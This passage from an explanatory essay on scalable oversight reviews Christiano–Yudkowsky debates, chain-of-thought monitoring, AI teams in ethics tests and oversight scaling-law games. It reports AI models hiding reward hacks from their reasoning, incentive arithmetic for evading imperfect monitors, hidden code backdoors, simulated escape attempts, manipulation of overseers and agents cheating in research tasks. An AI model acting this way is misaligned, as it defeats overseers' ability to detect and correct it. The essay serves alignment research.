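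Enough of these answers can measure how often an AI is right, even if nobody knows the right answer to any question. Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, and an expert rules out one wrong answer chosen at random. When the AI is right, the expert never rules out its answer. When the AI is wrong, the expert rules out its answer one time in *K* − 1. If *q* is the share of questions on which the expert rules out the AI's answer, then

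accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*.

With four possible answers and *q* = 10%, the AI is right about 70% of the time. The method requires less expertise, but at that accuracy it needs nearly four times as many questions as it would with known answers for the same precision. The paper also used this kind of feedback to improve the design of an AI system automatically, so such feedback can serve as a training signal as well as a test.

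The formula depends on experts ruling out wrong answers at random. If they tend to rule out the silliest answer, which the AI would seldom choose, *q* will be too low and the AI will look better than it is. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it suits a diagnosis better than a bus network. It gives no protection against Yudkowsky's hidden phone signals, because nobody would think to list them.

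### When the agent writes down its reasons

Today's most capable language models write out their reasoning before answering, and people or other models can read this chain of thought. Christiano could only hope for this in 2016. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes models that sometimes wrote in plain language how they intended to get round a task. In the same study, GPT-4o, an older model, was much better at detecting reward hacking in programming work when it could read the reasoning than when it could see only the agent's actions and outputs.

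This form of informed oversight seems to take little extra work, but it depends on the agent continuing to write down what matters. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model used terms related to reward hacking 61% less often over the course of training, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

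Suppose those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, and the run began with 100 shortcuts. The reasoning would have failed to reveal about 11 of them. By the end there would have been 126, with about 46 unrevealed. An overseer who only counted mentions would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by a quarter and the number of unrevealed shortcuts had grown fourfold.

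This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Google also did a similar run in which developers hid the reasoning from the grading process. In that run, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first run. After being penalised for mentioning its hacks, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of them, so its reasoning still provided some evidence, though less than before.

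Google treats the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. For the same reason, Shah and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that developers might avoid using a monitor as a training signal.

This advice is awkward for overseer-based designs, which use the overseer's judgement as the training signal. In informed oversight, the overseer is supposed to learn the agent's reasons and rate the action accordingly. If an agent gets a low rating because it admitted to a shortcut, training penalises the admission as well as the shortcut. As in the hospital stop example, the agent can improve its rating either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and the second is often easier.

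Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives when an agent earns rewards for finishing a task and penalties when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the task earns 6 points if the agent follows the rule and 10 if it doesn't, and getting caught costs 20. If the monitor catches a violation with probability *d*, breaking the rule pays whenever

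10 − 20*d* > 6,

which is whenever *d* is below 20%. A better monitor can raise *d* above that level, but further training can also make the agent better at avoiding the monitor, which lowers *d* again. Baum argues that more training can therefore make such an agent less safe.

Baum also argues that the same pressure can distort an agent's reasoning even when nobody scores that reasoning. If an agent convinces itself that a rule doesn't apply, and then gets more reward by ignoring it, training will strengthen that way of reasoning. An overseer reading the agent's reasoning would find an apparently sincere argument and no sign of an intention to cheat. Baum's argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of how often this happens. But *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning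 is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet. The written reasoning of such a model is weaker evidence of good behaviour, though the model won't necessarily use this ability to deceive anyone.

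*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. This is encouraging, although counts of cheating include only the cases that somebody detects.

An overseer who could read the agent's internal computations would depend less on the agent's own account of them. Shah and colleagues hoped that interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, would eventually let people check whether an AI's explanation matches its actual reasoning, but in 2025 they judged the field too young for that. Until it matures, developers can have one group of reviewers read the agent's stated reasoning and keep their findings out of the training score. This keeps the reasoning more informative, but developers give up the most direct way to train out the problems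 the reviewers find.

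## Does a system built from aligned agents stay aligned?

An overseer and its sub-agents could together do something that none of them wants, even if the overseer judges every piece of work correctly and every sub-agent means well. Iterated amplification could lose alignment when copies of a model combine into a team, or when developers train a new model to imitate that team.

### The bureaucracy argument

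The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who speaks only English but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for handling symbols. Searle thought that nothing in this arrangement understood Chinese. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky argues that the whole system can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. He also argues that if the room orders dinner in Chinese, the man's own taste in food has no effect on the order.

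Christiano had described a tree of one-day workers to Yudkowsky. Nobody in the tree has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and argued against trusting it.

1. An agent's good intentions guide only the decisions it understands.
2. No agent in the bureaucracy knows which actions have which consequences, or why.
3. The bureaucracy as a whole has to work with ideas that no single agent understands, or it couldn't do harder work than they can.
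4. The agents' good intentions therefore don't govern how the bureaucracy uses those ideas.

A worker asked to count the people passing a street corner at 8 a.m. can't tell whether the count will help someone place a bus stop or plan an ambush. Permission to refuse wouldn't help, because the worker wouldn't know when to use it. Yudkowsky concludes that "all the parts are aligned" isn't enough and that Christiano needs some further assumption, though he doesn't conclude that every such system is dangerous.

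Christiano agrees that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned", as he wrote in the discussion of Wei Dai's essay *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). But he told Yudkowsky that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, meaning processes that try many options and keep whatever scores well on some standard. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no harmful process of this kind, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing one that is harmful, and repeat.

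On this view, a hall full of people doing sums won't produce a plot against anyone, because nothing in the hall selects for plots. The danger begins if the sums carry out a search. For example, the workers might unknowingly run a program that tries millions of plans and keeps those they rate highest. Yudkowsky expects such a program to find plans that fool them. Christiano accepts that aligned workers could run a harmful search like this, and says they would then be "back to square one".

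So the two disagree mainly about whether a tree can do hard work without such a search. Christiano's reply weakens the fourth step of the argument, but it relies on workers not starting a harmful search, which is hard when each of them sees only a fragment of the task. A careless question may be enough to start one. In Christiano's example, a worker asks for the fastest way to make the user some toast, and someone reasoning backwards from that goal might decide to make sure nobody can interrupt the toasting. The worker should ask for the fastest way that leaves the user in control, or ask for each method's drawbacks along with the method.

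An outsider might also start a search on purpose. In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and *Prize for probable problems* records the results. One of his safety measures limits workers to very short messages so that no message can manipulate its reader. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for arguing that a useful system of such workers could probably still run any program if somebody gave it the right input. Computer systems often have this ability by accident, and hackers exploit it by stringing together harmless fragments of a program already on the machine. William Saunders added that short messages might make the attack harder for the workers to notice. Limiting message length could therefore make the whole system more vulnerable even though it protects each worker.

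### Messages that spread because they persuade

Wentworth, who doubted that people can split every hard problem, describes a pressure that can arise even when everyone involved is honest and doing their best. A worker near the bottom of a huge tree ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the argument is gripping, the next person up passes it on, whether or not it's true.

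In the tree of 19,531 people described earlier, a message from the lowest level reaches the top only if five people in a row pass it on. Suppose each of them passes on a dull message half the time and a gripping one 90% of the time. Then 3% of dull messages (0.5⁵) and 59% of gripping ones (0.9⁵) reach the top. If both kinds were equally common at the bottom, the person at the top would see about 19 gripping messages for every dull one. Adding levels makes this selection stronger, and widening the tree gives it more messages to act on. Regular experiments would weaken the effect, because a persuasive falsehood can still fail a test, but many of the questions people want to give such a tree can't be tested quickly.

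Distillation could make this worse. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, gives an example in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*. An overseer, again called Hugh, asks several copies of a model for a plan and stops them all as soon as one produces a plan he likes. Developers then train the next model to do this team's work faster, which means producing answers that Hugh will accept. Armstrong expects that after a few more rounds, the model would be extremely good at manipulating Hugh. If Hugh screens out copies that seem manipulative, he selects for copies that seem honest, and a dishonest copy may be better at seeming honest than an honest one.

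Hugh can't read everything, so he depends on the copies for summaries and forecasts. If they all share a slight bias, every summary will push him in the same direction, whether or not they conspire. Even a summary that contains only true statements can do this through its order and omissions.

Armstrong thinks developers could easily patch the particular problems he found, but he worries about the ones nobody has thought of and wants a principled reason to believe that few remain. Christiano hasn't given one. He lists three possible harmful pressures: the spread of catchy ideas, the deliberate optimising that workers do to stay competitive, and the scheming that people occasionally fall into by themselves. He says he is struggling with all three but sees plausible ways to deal with them.

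### Teams of agents in practice

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of AI agents behaves as well as one agent working alone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 worked on 12 tasks, either alone or as a team of copies with different roles. Each task set a business goal against an ethical one. Ten were to write consulting proposals, based on real cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies. In one, a regional bank wanted to raise its profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to write software that recommends news articles, where false stories attract more views, and software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

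The teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. For the consulting proposals, the ethics score mostly measured whether a proposal followed the principles Anthropic publishes for its models. Single agents refused more tasks, but that accounted for only about a fifth of the difference. People rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them, and gave single agents an average of 0.72 out of 1 and teams 0.38.

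The transcripts show that when a manager agent divided up a job, it often left the ethical requirement out of the instructions, and agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections didn't consider it on their own. Single agents saw the whole problem and always considered the requirement. They usually built hard-coded safeguards into news recommenders, while the teams almost never did. Yudkowsky's second premise, that no worker sees the consequences, describes this quite well.

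Some agents objected, but their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. As a result, the agent that wrote the final proposal heard mainly from agents that had not objected. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that would recommend as much misinformation as possible. The agent reviewing it had written a more balanced algorithm for the same system, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

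Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how much lower the teams scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.483 lower | 0.045 lower |
| News recommendations | 0.142 lower | 0.142 lower |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 lower | 0.007 lower |

Better training of the individual model nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams in two settings. In the news task, it improved both equally, so the gap stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no general gap, but it scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

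These results show that a team can behave worse than its members but doesn't always. They don't test Christiano's design, because the requests themselves rewarded profit, so the pressure he wants to exclude was present from the start. Also, nobody had trained the agents to pass on ethical requirements when they split up a task.

### Can agents learn to be helpful in small pieces?

To pass on a requirement like "keep the user in control", a worker has to know what it means in the case at hand. Wei Dai doubts that workers can know this if they see only small pieces of the task. He compares the problem to translation, where a good translator knows far more about a language than she can put into words. She can use much of that knowledge only when she reads a whole sentence, so it is unavailable to workers who each see one word.

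Dai thinks helpfulness may be similar. When someone asks for a favour, we guess what they mean, weigh the request against other things they care about, and leave the important decisions to them, though most of us couldn't explain how. If developers split this skill into pieces small enough to be safe, Dai expects the resulting overseer to take every request too literally and miss ambiguities. A more capable system could later learn the skill from books or from people outside the tree, but he sees the same dilemma there. Long conversations might let the system corrupt its teachers, while short ones would leave out most of what the teachers know.

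Christiano gave this essay and the discussion around it $5,000, the largest of his prizes. He replied that the workers don't need to do as much as Dai had assumed. Suppose a user tells an AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks into a bank. Christiano calls the AI incompetent if it didn't realise the user would object, and incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would stop it. Hiding something from the user takes a deliberate act, so he thinks workers can reliably avoid it even if they understand the user poorly. He expects their understanding to improve as amplification continues, so long as they remain open to correction.

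Dai later added a note to the essay saying that he had used "corrigibility" in a slightly different sense from Christiano. A system that is corrigible only in Christiano's sense might still hack a bank by mistake. Christiano thinks a competent agent would avoid that error, but he has no precise definition of the property he wants workers to preserve. Stuart Armstrong questioned the idea in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), and Christiano replied that if there is a useful concept here, it "has definitely not been pinned down yet", and that he knew of no training method that would guarantee it.

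### The trouble with exact copies

Distillation raises separate problems, even for the exact copies that Yudkowsky would trust. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers an AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. He finds this more sensible than it first appears, but "ultimately seriously flawed".

Yudkowsky argues that imitating something exactly generally takes more ability than outperforming it, because the imitator needs all of the original's abilities as well as its own. Building a Go program that beats the old master Shusaku would be easier than building one whose games scholars couldn't tell from his. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator, but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

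An AI that could copy a person perfectly would therefore probably be more capable than any person. Developers would need this AI before they could begin the process meant to make powerful AI safe, and they would have no reason yet to trust it. They could settle for a rougher copy made by a weaker AI, but then they would have to know which of the person's qualities the copy had lost. Its successors would be copies of teams of such copies.

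Yudkowsky recalls Christiano suggesting a way to get honest imitations of a person from untrusted predictors. Developers would train a million varied predictors, hoping that at least one was honest. When the predictors disagreed about what the person would write next, developers would ask the person and drop the predictors that had done badly.

This would work slowly against a patient liar. Suppose a dishonest predictor matches the honest one except that it reserves a millionth of its probability for harmful messages it hopes to slip in. Each time the real person writes something ordinary, the honest predictor turns out to have been very slightly more accurate. After a million checks, the odds in its favour have grown by only

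1.000001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7,

and it takes about seven million checks to reach 1,000 to 1. In Yudkowsky's example, each check takes a person a whole day.

Christiano thought a cleverer procedure would need far fewer checks, but he agreed that a system a million times slower than its rivals would be useless. He has since become pessimistic about using large groups of predictors at all. He now expects imperfect copies instead, which may make many mistakes, and he wants to ensure only that they never work towards something harmful.

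### When the copy has a different aim

Inner alignment can also fail during distillation. A model that tries to say what the team would say would get the same training score as one that copies the team only while it expects to be checked. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that training may happen to favour models that search for something other than what it rewards. Good behaviour in training also shows only how a model acts on average in similar situations, and its later work may be quite different.

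Yudkowsky considers this one of the central difficulties, and points out that evolution failed to make people care only about reproduction. Christiano thinks comparing training to evolution is too pessimistic. Nothing in evolution checked what creatures wanted, whereas developers can test a model in situations where different aims would lead to different behavior. He also thinks training for corrigibility is more like breeding animals to be docile than breeding them to pursue a complicated goal.

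He doesn't rely on that, however. He wants assurance that even a distilled model's worst behaviour won't be malign, meaning that the model never uses its intelligence against its overseers. He has suggested three ways to get this assurance, all of which depend on an overseer smarter than the model.

In adversarial training, an opponent, human or AI, searches for inputs that make the model behave badly, and developers train the model on those inputs. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* describes an attempt to do this for a system that writes stories and must never describe an injury. The attempt included a tool to help people find passages that the system's filter missed. But the opponent can never find every kind of failure. If it takes 2ᴺ seconds of searching to find the *N*th kind, a year's search will find 24 kinds and a second year will find only one more. A model in wide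 use would eventually encounter others.

In **verification**, developers try to prove mathematically that no input can make the model behave badly. This requires an exact definition of "badly", which nobody can write down. Christiano suggests using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the definition, and proving that the fast model never does anything the slow one would classify as catastrophic. Developers would still need a way to get the first trusted model.

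**Transparency.** Developers look inside the model to see what it computes. Christiano imagines aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans solve every problem they receive, so testing their behaviour reveals nothing wrong. If the aliens could read the humans' minds, they might learn that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they could escape. Christiano hopes this method will work because a model becomes skilled only at what it practises in training. If it can scheme intelligently, some of the machinery for scheming should be active during training, when an overseer could find it.

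Hubinger describes how these checks would fit into iterated amplification. Before developers give the model each new team to copy, a human working with the current model examines that model for deception. Together, the human and model are at least as capable as any team the model has learned to copy. But the model may still be more capable than this pair, because distillation succeeds only if the model finds shortcuts that the team didn't use. Even a less capable model might escape detection if hiding a bad aim is easier than finding one. Hubinger therefore suggests checking for a simpler property, whether the model chooses its answers only by how closely they match what the ideal tree of people would say, since a model that never considers the effects of its answers has no reason to deceive anyone.

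The examiner's verdict could also become part of the training score, to remove deception as it appears. Google's accident with written reasoning shows the risk. Christiano warned in 2018 that repeated selection could remove the failures overseers understand and leave the ones they don't. If transparency tools revealed a potential catastrophe in an already precarious project, he would treat it as a near miss and rethink the whole project rather than train the problem away and continue.

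### Does "aligned" keep its meaning?

All of this assumes that a weak agent and a much stronger one can be aligned in the same sense. Armstrong doubts this in *ALBA*, an essay named after Christiano's first version of the procedure. He imagines a reward that matches human happiness perfectly in every ordinary situation and in a few strange ones that people have tested. Each agent passes this reward on to a stronger successor without error. Eventually one agent becomes powerful enough to push the world into untested situations where the reward no longer matches human happiness. The agent before it fully agrees to this, because both have exactly the same goal.

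Armstrong thinks we can call most agents aligned only for certain tasks and certain levels of power. For example, a spam filter is aligned so long as it can't influence who sends messages. Let *T*ₙ be the tasks of the *n*th agent, *A*ₙ, and let *P*ₙ be the policies it can choose from. Armstrong accepts that training could probably preserve alignment in this sense:

if *A*ₙ is aligned on *T*ₙ using *P*ₙ, then *A*ₙ₊₁ is aligned on *T*ₙ using *P*ₙ.

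But developers want *A*ₙ₊₁ to be aligned on *T*ₙ₊₁ using *P*ₙ₊₁, where the tasks are harder and it has more options. Success on the earlier tasks doesn't establish that it will be.

He also doubts that a sub-agent can be aligned without knowing the wider context. Suppose a sub-agent has to drive somebody to an important meeting, and there is a pigeon in the road. Whether it should brake depends on how urgent the meeting is and, in principle, on whether the pigeon is the last of its species. The sub-agent needs either the full context or instructions for every such choice. If every sub-agent gets the full context, the work is no longer really split.

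Christiano thought it very reasonable to ask whether his concepts make sense, and said his whole approach might break down here. But he defines alignment as trying to do what people want, not as having the right reward. In Armstrong's story, some agent gives its successor a reward that would be disastrous if the successor pursued it with enough power. If people could see that this was against their interests, the agent hasn't done its best for them. Christiano added that he can try to help a person without knowing what she really wants, and could do the same for an alien whose mind worked nothing like his own.

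This answers the charge that the word has no stable meaning, but one commenter described a practical problem that remains. The mismatch between the reward and people's interests may be invisible until the damage is done, and even an agent doing its best can miss it. Christiano regards this as part of the general problem of making machine learning reliable in new situations and hopes to deal with it separately. Armstrong disagreed that the two problems can be separated so neatly.

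In the discussion of *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, Christiano said that an aligned AI has to be competent and help people stay in control while they work out what they value, but doesn't need to share their deepest values. Dai asked how anyone could establish that a trained model meets this standard when nobody understands its workings. Christiano replied that he would use a toaster without understanding how engineers design toasters, if he had watched an engineer less capable than himself build it and seen that it made toast. Dai answered that a toaster can't do much to its owner's reasoning, while a microprocessor might contain a back door that no ordinary inspection would find. Christiano's example also depends on the engineer being less capable than the inspector, but developers may have to inspect a system more capable than they are.

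### How small failures add up

Even if nothing is working against the overseer, a large system has many chances to fail. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano expects copies of himself to honestly try to help one another and correct mistakes, but he imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to see the world destroyed. In a tree of 19,531 copies, the chance that at least one is having such a day is about 2%, so if a single copy can ruin the final answer, the tree is far less trustworthy than one copy alone.

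Errors accumulate in the same way along a chain. If a task has 100 steps, each of which succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that they all succeed is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Voting helps here, as it did with the Towers of Hanoi. If three copies do each step and their failures are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 99.97%,

and all 100 steps succeed about 97% of the time. This triples the work.

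But copies of one model share blind spots. Suppose these account for half of the 1% failure rate. Voting can't correct them, so the chance of finishing all 100 steps is only about 60%, or about 61% with a thousand copies voting on each step instead of three. If all the failures came from shared blind spots, voting would leave the chance at 37%. Voting can correct for Christiano's rare bad day, but not for an input that would corrupt any copy of him, which is why he treats protection against such inputs as a separate problem.

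*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how far current models' failures are shared. The researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and kept only those that at least one model had already got wrong, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on everyday questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When required to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the same five averaged 86%.

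The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on one try. If its failures were independent, at least one of four tries at a question would almost always be right, but this happened for 97.9% of questions. The model got nearly the same few questions wrong every time, so a vote among its copies would have corrected almost nothing. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model never got right in six tries, so voting could help only with the other half.

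These shared blind spots are also hard to find by testing. A model that failed one question usually answered its three close variants correctly every time, so an overseer who had tried only those variants would have seen no errors. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which reflects a model's competence and not its intentions. But an overseer who relies on several copies to catch one another's failures of competence or intention needs those failures to be independent.

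Using models from different companies should make failures less alike, though it doesn't make them independent. Kelly and colleagues found that different models tended to fail the same question in a group of variants. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models, which came from three companies, failed the same variant.

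## How large a gap in ability can oversight bridge?

An overseer with good helpers might be able to manage an agent slightly more capable than itself but not one that is far more capable. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes as this gap widens. They treat oversight as a contest between an overseer and a usually more capable adversary that tries to get something past it.

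They measure ability with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the adversary's rating is *d* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

An overseer wins half the time against an equal opponent, about 24% of the time when it trails by 200 points, and about 9% when it trails by 400.

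Each language model in the study has a general rating and two ratings for every game, one as overseer and one as adversary. The general rating is a rough measure of overall ability and comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. A model with a much higher general rating than another may have only a small lead in a particular game.

Engels and colleagues expected skill at a game to rise with general ability only within a certain range. A slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game of chess, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are. Between these limits, the researchers assume a straight line, whose slope is the number of points of game skill gained per point of general ability. They checked this by having models write programs to play a simple game, in which two players take turns adding between one and four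 to a running total and whoever reaches 21 wins. The weakest models' programs did badly, and programs improved steadily with the models' ability until a model found the winning strategy, after which extra ability made no difference.

### Four games

The researchers then turned to four games that resemble real oversight more closely.

In the game Mafia, five villagers act as the overseers, and one hidden enemy eliminates a villager each night. The villagers win if they identify the enemy and vote it out before it eliminates too many of them. More capable models played both roles better, but extra ability helped the villagers more than it helped the enemy.

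In Debate, the overseer is a judge who can't see the source material and decides after three rounds which of two models is right. More capable judges generally did better, but more capable debaters gained nothing, as one would expect when both sides improve together. On one of the four question sets, however, more capable judges barely did better.

In Backdoor Code, the adversary hides a flaw in a working program. It wins if the program still passes its original tests, gives a wrong answer to an input the adversary has chosen, and doesn't arouse the reviewer's suspicion. Extra ability helped the adversary much more than it helped the reviewer. More of the stronger adversaries' backdoors worked, but reviewers spotted the working ones about as often as those written by weaker models.

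In Wargames, a role-play about an AI company, one model plays an AI that tries to escape over five simulated months, another plays the monitor that tries to stop it, and a third narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped. The monitor won more often when a better model played it, but better models were no more successful at escaping, possibly because all the models tried much the same strategies. The narrator also repeated details, naming the scientist whom the AI tried to manipulate Dr Anya Sharma in 12% of the transcripts.

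In an ideal oversight game, the overseer would have an advantage over an equally capable adversary, and extra ability would help the overseer more than it would help the adversary. Backdoor Code has the first property but not the second.

### Many small steps

Developers can try to bridge a wide gap in small steps. Bootstrapping and iterated amplification both rely on nested oversight, in which each model that passes supervision then supervises a slightly more capable one.

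Smaller steps make each contest easier, but there are more of them and the overseer has to win every one. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose the overseer's role is worth 600 points, so that an overseer has a 600-point lead in the game over an adversary of equal general ability. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. If the total gap is *D* points and the chain has *n* equal steps, the formula of Engels and colleagues gives the chance that they all succeed as

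[1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − 600)/400))]ⁿ.

For a gap of 400 points, the results are as follows.

| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 200 | 91% | 83% |
| 4 | 100 | 95% | 80% |
| 20 | 20 | 97% | 50% |

Two steps succeed more often than one, but beyond two, the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit of making each contest easier. Nesting helps far more when the gap is wide. Under the same assumptions, but with a gap of 1,200 points, a single step succeeds 3% of the time, while a chain of seven succeeds 57%.

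Whether it is better to bridge a gap in ability in one step or through a chain of intermediate overseers depends on how much advantage the overseer's role provides. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best if the role provides no advantage. In that case, the chance of bridging a gap of 400 Elo points is 9% in one step and 6% in two. If the advantage is very large, they prove that the best chain has about one step for every 174 points of the gap.

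They applied the same kind of calculation to their four games, using the slopes they measured and the best number of steps for each game. The table gives their estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability.

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success means the overseer wins every contest in the chain. Debate's success rate of 51.7% is by far the highest of the four games, but it is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the other three games, an overseer that acted at random would almost never win.

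These are poor odds for a safety system, but they are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were more than 274 points apart, and the researchers ran only single contests, not a chain. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest adversaries did little better than 50% against the weakest reviewers. The 10% estimate therefore assumes that the fitted lines continue well beyond the models in the study, all of which date from early 2025 or before.

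The games also differ from real oversight. The adversaries deceived because a prompt told them to, and role-playing an escape is very different from attempting one. The backdoors were often obvious to people, whereas a real attacker might spread one over many files. The debaters always opposed each other, but advanced models might cooperate to fool the judge. Multiplying the chances of success at each step also assumes that the steps are independent. If one model fools its overseer, that untrustworthy model becomes the next overseer, and models with shared blind spots may all miss the same problem.

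Even a good chain becomes risky if developers have to rely on it repeatedly. If each use fails with probability *p*, the chance of having avoided any failure drops to one half after

ln(½) / ln(1 − *p*)

uses. That is between six and seven uses if *p* is 10%, and about 69 if *p* is 1%.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

The four games test whether an overseer can catch an adversary, but they involve no training. In overseer-based designs, the overseer's judgements must also improve the agent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that a weaker system that can judge a stronger one accurately can also give it useful feedback.

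Earlier experiments had shown that oversight can bridge some gaps in ability. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and others ran a "sandwiching" study, so called because the AI's ability lay between that of ordinary people and experts. People who used the AI as an assistant answered questions better than either they or the AI did alone. In 2023 Collin Burns and others tested weak-to-strong supervision, in which weak models label the training data for strong ones. The strong models outperformed the weak ones but, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, simple training didn't recover their full ability. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a 2024 study of weak models judging strong ones, in which oversight worked under some conditions but failed when the gap became too large.

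The best recent figure is far higher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set AI agents to work on the problem Burns had posed. They measured progress by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak one, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means the student is right about 65% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means about 79%.

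The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion, both tiny by current standards. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which ran their own experiments and shared their findings, reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

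Several of the methods they found use what the strong model has already learned to correct its weaker teacher. One estimates when the teacher's label is likely to be wrong and relies more on the strong model's answer in those cases. Another trains only on examples where the teacher's label fits the way the strong model already groups similar examples. These methods suit a strong model that can work out the answer but hasn't learned to give it. They would be much less reassuring with a model that had a reason to mislead its teacher, because they rely on the model's answer most where the teacher is weakest.

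The methods also didn't always work in other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's normal training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic attributes this partly to the trial, which tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method.

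A more basic limitation is that the AI researchers could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against the correct answers. Their methods use only weak labels, but the scores helped them choose those methods. Developers who supervise a system on questions that nobody can answer will have no such scores. The AI researchers also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge and used the results. The human researchers caught these tricks, which were still simple enough for them to understand.

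General ability may also be the wrong thing to measure in an overseer. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested whether nine language models acting as safety monitors could tell two kinds of case apart. In the clearest version of the test, a 20-line program could do this perfectly, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, where guessing would score 50%. The more capable monitors were not noticeably better, although a test of nine models could have revealed only a large difference. Models that were told what to compare scored 99.7% or more. The monitors were able to do the job but didn't know what to look for, so a more capable overseer might have failed in the same way.

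*Thinking Out Loud* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which strong models deceived their weak supervisors, and did so more as the gap in capability grew. If that holds generally, a wider gap makes an agent both harder to check and more likely to deceive its overseer.

### Does the gap grow with each generation?

Nested oversight would be easiest if each new model were only slightly more capable than the last. The discussion of Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025 included an argument about whether this is true. Hubinger thought that the models of the time were quite well aligned, but that this was weak evidence about later ones, because people could still read a record of what a model had done and see whether anything was wrong. They sometimes needed AI help because the records were long, but they could understand the work itself. In Transformer's *No,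 alignment isn’t solved*, Leike similarly describes current alignment work as "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

One commenter thought developers might never face a wide gap, because an aligned model can help align a successor that is only slightly smarter. For most of its training, the successor is less capable than its supervisor, so developers can instil good values early and then preserve them. He compared this to a proof by induction, which shows that a claim holds for the first case and that each case implies the next. His first case was Claude 3 Opus, which he considered aligned, and he took the sandwiching study as evidence for the step from one model to the next.

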